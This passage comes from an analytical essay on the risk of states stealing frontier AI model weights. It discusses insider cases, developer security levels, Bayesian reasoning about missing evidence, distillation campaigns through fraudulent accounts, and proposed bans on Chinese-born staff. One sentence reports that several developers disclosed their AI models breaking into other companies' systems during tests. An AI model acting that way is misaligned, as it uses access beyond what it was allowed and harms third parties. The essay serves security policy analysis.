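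Jacob Coxon made the boldest claim, saying in an October 2026 podcast interview that he was 90% sure China had spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early stages of model training at the two companies before resigning from Anthropic that September. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that he named nobody and said that staff talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a South China Morning Post story.

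Coxon worked at both companies, but a researcher wouldn't normally see the results of a counterintelligence investigation. Even a very small chance that any given employee is a spy could justify his 90% estimate. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, as in Dean's forecast, the chance of at least one spy would be over 99%. But that rate is a guess, and a spy who can describe a training method may be unable to copy the weights.

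### From a lesser attacker to a greater one

The strongest version of the argument from Ding to states has four steps:

1. A poorly organised employee copied confidential files from Google for about a year before anyone stopped him.
2. A state service has far more people, money, time and skill than he had.
3. An attacker who is stronger in every relevant way can take anything that a weaker attacker can take.
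4. A state service could therefore take a leading model's weights.

The first three steps support only a narrower conclusion, that a state could take the files Ding took. Suppose a theft succeeds when the attacker's strength, A, is greater than the strength of the controls, C. Ding succeeded, so A(Ding) > C(documents). Since A(state) > A(Ding), A(state) > C(documents). Step 4 needs A(state) > C(weights), and so far we know nothing about C(weights). The argument needs another premise, either that Google guarded its weights no better than its documents, or that the extra protection was too small to cancel out the state's advantage.

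Even the narrower conclusion holds only if the state can get the kind of access Ding already had. It is easy to believe that a state could get such access to documents that thousands of employees could open, because intelligence services have repeatedly recruited employees and taken over their accounts.

The missing premise is much harder to establish for weights, because a developer can guard them much more closely than its documents, and Ding's case doesn't show whether Google did.

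The best public evidence for step 4 comes from outside the insider cases. In 2025, Anthropic said its security claims did not cover state programmes that specifically target it or insiders with lasting access to its weights. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. If so, a leading state's standard operation would have a good chance of stealing most developers' weights, and step 4 is probably true.

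That estimate is one specialist's judgement, and the speaker said that no developer states its level publicly. Someone who accepts the estimate hardly needs Ding's case to reach the conclusion, and the case need not persuade someone who thinks developers guard their weights much better, even if they accept everything prosecutors said about Ding.

### If the state recruits someone with access

An advocate can reply that a state could recruit an employee who already works with the weights instead of breaking through the controls around them. This argument is much better, and Ding's case supports it more directly, because Google missed the warning signs that Ding had another job and might have missed the same signs in an employee who worked with weights.

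How much a state gains by recruiting insiders depends partly on how many people have access to the weights. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading American developer could work with weights in late 2024, and that the share of compromised staff would peak at 1% in 2026. If each of 1,000 people had an independent 1% chance of working for a foreign service, at least one would almost certainly be a spy. With only 20 people, the chance falls to about 18%. But a service would choose its targets, and could concentrate on those 20. Grassley and Banks asked the companies how many people had access to weights and how the number had changed, but no answers appear to be public.

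A state that recruits an employee gains inside access but may still fail to take the weights. The employee might need a second person's approval to get them out, and an egress limit could make the transfer take weeks.

An employee recruited for their knowledge of training methods would face fewer obstacles. Aschenbrenner still thought developers could protect their insights. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away enough in an hour to destroy the firm's advantage. He guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. But trading firms mainly have to worry about competitors hiring their staff, so their success is weaker evidence that a company could keep its methods from an intelligence service willing to threaten an employee's family.

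### What silence can show

Others draw the opposite conclusion. No one has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, so they infer that perhaps no state has, or perhaps the defences work.

The first inference assumes that a theft would probably have become public, which requires somebody to detect it and somebody to disclose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers would detect half of all state thefts of weights, and that one in five of the detected thefts would become public. Only 10% of thefts would then become public. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that a theft had happened should lower that estimate only to about 18% after hearing of none. If developers detected 90% of thefts and 90% of those became public, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

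The real figures are probably closer to the first pair. Google took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, and Microsoft never worked out how hackers got its signing key. The duty to disclose is also weak. Lohn (2026), who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US government commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that California's and New York's AI laws make only "generic demands for incident reporting". He suggested that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be able to order developers to report breaches. Grassley and Banks had to ask whether the companies had a policy for telling the government about a theft of weights.

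Developers do sometimes publish embarrassing news. In the summer of 2026, several disclosed that their AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The Next Web notes that the developers disclosed every incident themselves and that regulators caught none. But the companies whose systems were broken into might have disclosed the incidents first. A developer whose weights had been copied could be the only victim. OpenAI kept the 2023 breach of its staff forum from the public for more than a year.

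Governments may also know more than they publish. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attached a classified annex to its November 2026 joint report on Chinese AI models, so officials have seen material that isn't in the public record. That material may or may not describe a theft of weights.

The claim that defences work also assumes that states have seriously tried to steal weights. Lohn said China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders probably didn't yet take human-level AI seriously enough to make their most extreme efforts. If they were right, the lack of known thefts may partly reflect a lack of determined attempts. This is why Khanna's request for data on failed attempts matters. If developers could show that capable state hackers had repeatedly reached the controls around the weights and failed to get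 past them, outsiders would have some evidence that the controls work. A developer that had detected no attempts might have missed them.

The lack of reported thefts doesn't reassure everyone in the industry. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he assumed that foreign spies had already obtained some sensitive information from American AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He thought they mainly wanted algorithmic insights, which can be a few lines of code. Amodei was asking for government help, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but his assumption is plausible because such a small theft would be very hard to detect.

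### How much one case should change a belief

Bayes' rule can keep these questions separate. The odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence are multiplied by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The figures below are invented and show only how the same case can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

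Suppose a theft like Ding's is six times as likely at a developer with weak document controls as at one with strong controls. Someone who started with even odds that Google's controls were weak should raise those odds to six to one, or about 86%, after learning of the theft.

A case like Ding's is weak evidence that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. Suppose the chance of seeing such a case is 0.50 if a state has stolen weights and 0.45 if none has. The first figure is slightly higher because poor security across the industry would make both kinds of theft more likely. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 divided by 0.45, or about 1.11. This would raise a 20% belief, or odds of 1 to 4, to odds of 1.11 to 4, or about 22%.

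A third question is whether a state could steal the weights if it tried. A company that is careless with documents may also be careless with weights, so the likelihood ratio should perhaps be higher than 1.11. But the controls on the two can differ so much that the ratio should be well below six.

| Claim | Invented likelihood ratio | Belief before the case | Belief after the case |
|---|---|---|---|
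| The developer's document controls are weak | 6 | 50% | 86% |
| A state could steal the weights if it tried | 1.5 | 50% | 60% |
| A state has already stolen the weights | 1.11 | 20% | 22% |

More cases like Ding's would strengthen the argument only modestly. Five independent cases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.11, would raise the probability from 20% to about 30%. The increase should be smaller in practice because the cases would probably not be independent, since weak document controls across the industry could explain all of them.

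A case like Ding's would raise a belief from 20% to 50% only if it were four times as likely in a world where a state had already stolen the weights. An advocate might argue for a ratio that far above 1.11, but it is hard to see why it would be so high. Ding began copying when he was looking for a better job in China, and he would presumably have done the same whether or not Chinese intelligence already had a frontier model. A ratio of four or more could easily be justified if prosecutors proved that a state had recruited someone with access to weights and that this person had copied part of the file.

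### Cheaper ways to catch up

Another objection is that a rival has little reason to attempt such a difficult theft when it can get much of what it wants more easily. Distillation is the main example. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June, according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI*.

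Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued an advisory on the practice. Developers can block suspicious accounts but have less control over other people's records of conversations with their models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying such conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks.

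China rejects the accusations and calls distillation common industry practice, according to Antena 3. Anthropic itself accepts that distillation is a legitimate training method that developers routinely use on their own models. The dispute is about whether a company may use it on a competitor's model without permission. Lohn said it was unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit this.

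No one outside these companies knows how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee found that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says the share is unknown for Kimi K3, Moonshot's leading model at the time. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that American threats of sanctions over intellectual property theft underplay Chinese innovation.

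Hiring is another route. Lohn says China has used programmes such as Thousand Talents to attract AI researchers, and has also coerced some into returning. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed job offers to almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. Recruiting through job offers is legal and can bring in knowledge that no file contains. A company can also build on models whose weights are already public. Lohn says Chinese developers led in open models by April 2026 and were competing mainly to spread cheap, good-enough models, while American companies were trying to build the most capable ones.

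These alternatives make theft of weights less likely, because a state has less to gain from it. The distillation campaigns also suggest that the companies running them didn't have the weights, since a company with a copy of Claude would hardly need thousands of fake accounts. But an intelligence service could have a copy without sharing it with companies.

The alternatives to theft are also incomplete, because a rival can't distil a model it can't use. Lohn gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which was unavailable to the public when he testified, and said that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He added that AI companies were holding records of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to a state's hackers even without a model. Theft becomes more attractive as developers get better at blocking distillation or further restrict their best models.

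A shortage of chips complicates the comparison. Transformer reports leaked comments in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei AI chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. A company in that position would gain a lot from stolen weights because it would not have to train the model itself, though it would still need chips to serve customers.

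Distillation, hiring and open models are therefore good reasons to expect fewer attempts to steal weights, particularly by companies selling ordinary AI services. They provide little evidence about whether an attempt would succeed.

### The cost of being wrong

If developers underestimate the danger, they may suffer a loss they can't reverse, because they can't make a thief delete a stolen model the way they can change a stolen password.

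Overestimating the danger is also harmful, because strict controls slow research. Aschenbrenner argued that a 10% slowdown could be bad for one laboratory but worthwhile for the United States if every laboratory accepted it, because keeping 90% of the country's pace would be better than letting China copy everything. This argument compares a small slowdown with total loss, so the case for strict controls is weaker if they slow research by much more than 10%, or if a determined state could get the weights anyway.

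Ding's case should rarely decide whether to pay for these controls. If a company would buy an expensive egress limit at a 22% risk, it would probably buy it at 20% too. The decision depends far more on what a thief could do with the model and how much the limit would reduce the risk. The same case might well justify new spending on document controls, where it could raise a belief from 50% to 86%.

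Mistaken suspicion could do the most harm to employees born in China. Grassley and Banks asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many had access to weights and which jobs they were barred from. Coxon wanted more vetting of all staff, but he rejected a "witch hunt" and said he wasn't accusing particular people. He predicted that Chinese nationals would probably face a ban, and called this a little sad because they were his friends.

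Such a ban would affect a large share of the field. According to figures from the think tank MacroPolo, cited by Antena 3, 38% of the leading AI researchers working in the United States were from China and 37% were American. The count is several years old and covers the whole country, so it doesn't give the share at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Nationality is a very poor way to identify a spy, though the concern about it has some basis. Xu Yanjun, the MSS officer who pursued GE's engineer, generally looked for people with connections to China, and Beijing can put pressure on relatives who still live there. But suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 300 of them born in China, and two Chinese spies, both in that group. Even with these hypothetical numbers, chosen to favour a ban on Chinese-born staff, the company would have to remove 298 innocent people to remove both spies, and China could respond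 by recruiting somebody else.

A ban could also help China by pushing engineers to work there. Lohn says that American policies that repelled foreign talent have already helped China's recruitment drive, and he recommends making the United States more welcoming to foreign researchers. An engineer who loses a job in San Francisco because of their nationality can take years of experience to a laboratory in Beijing without copying any files. Controls based on what a job involves avoid this problem. If everyone who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval, the company doesn't have to guess which employees a foreign intelligence service might approach.
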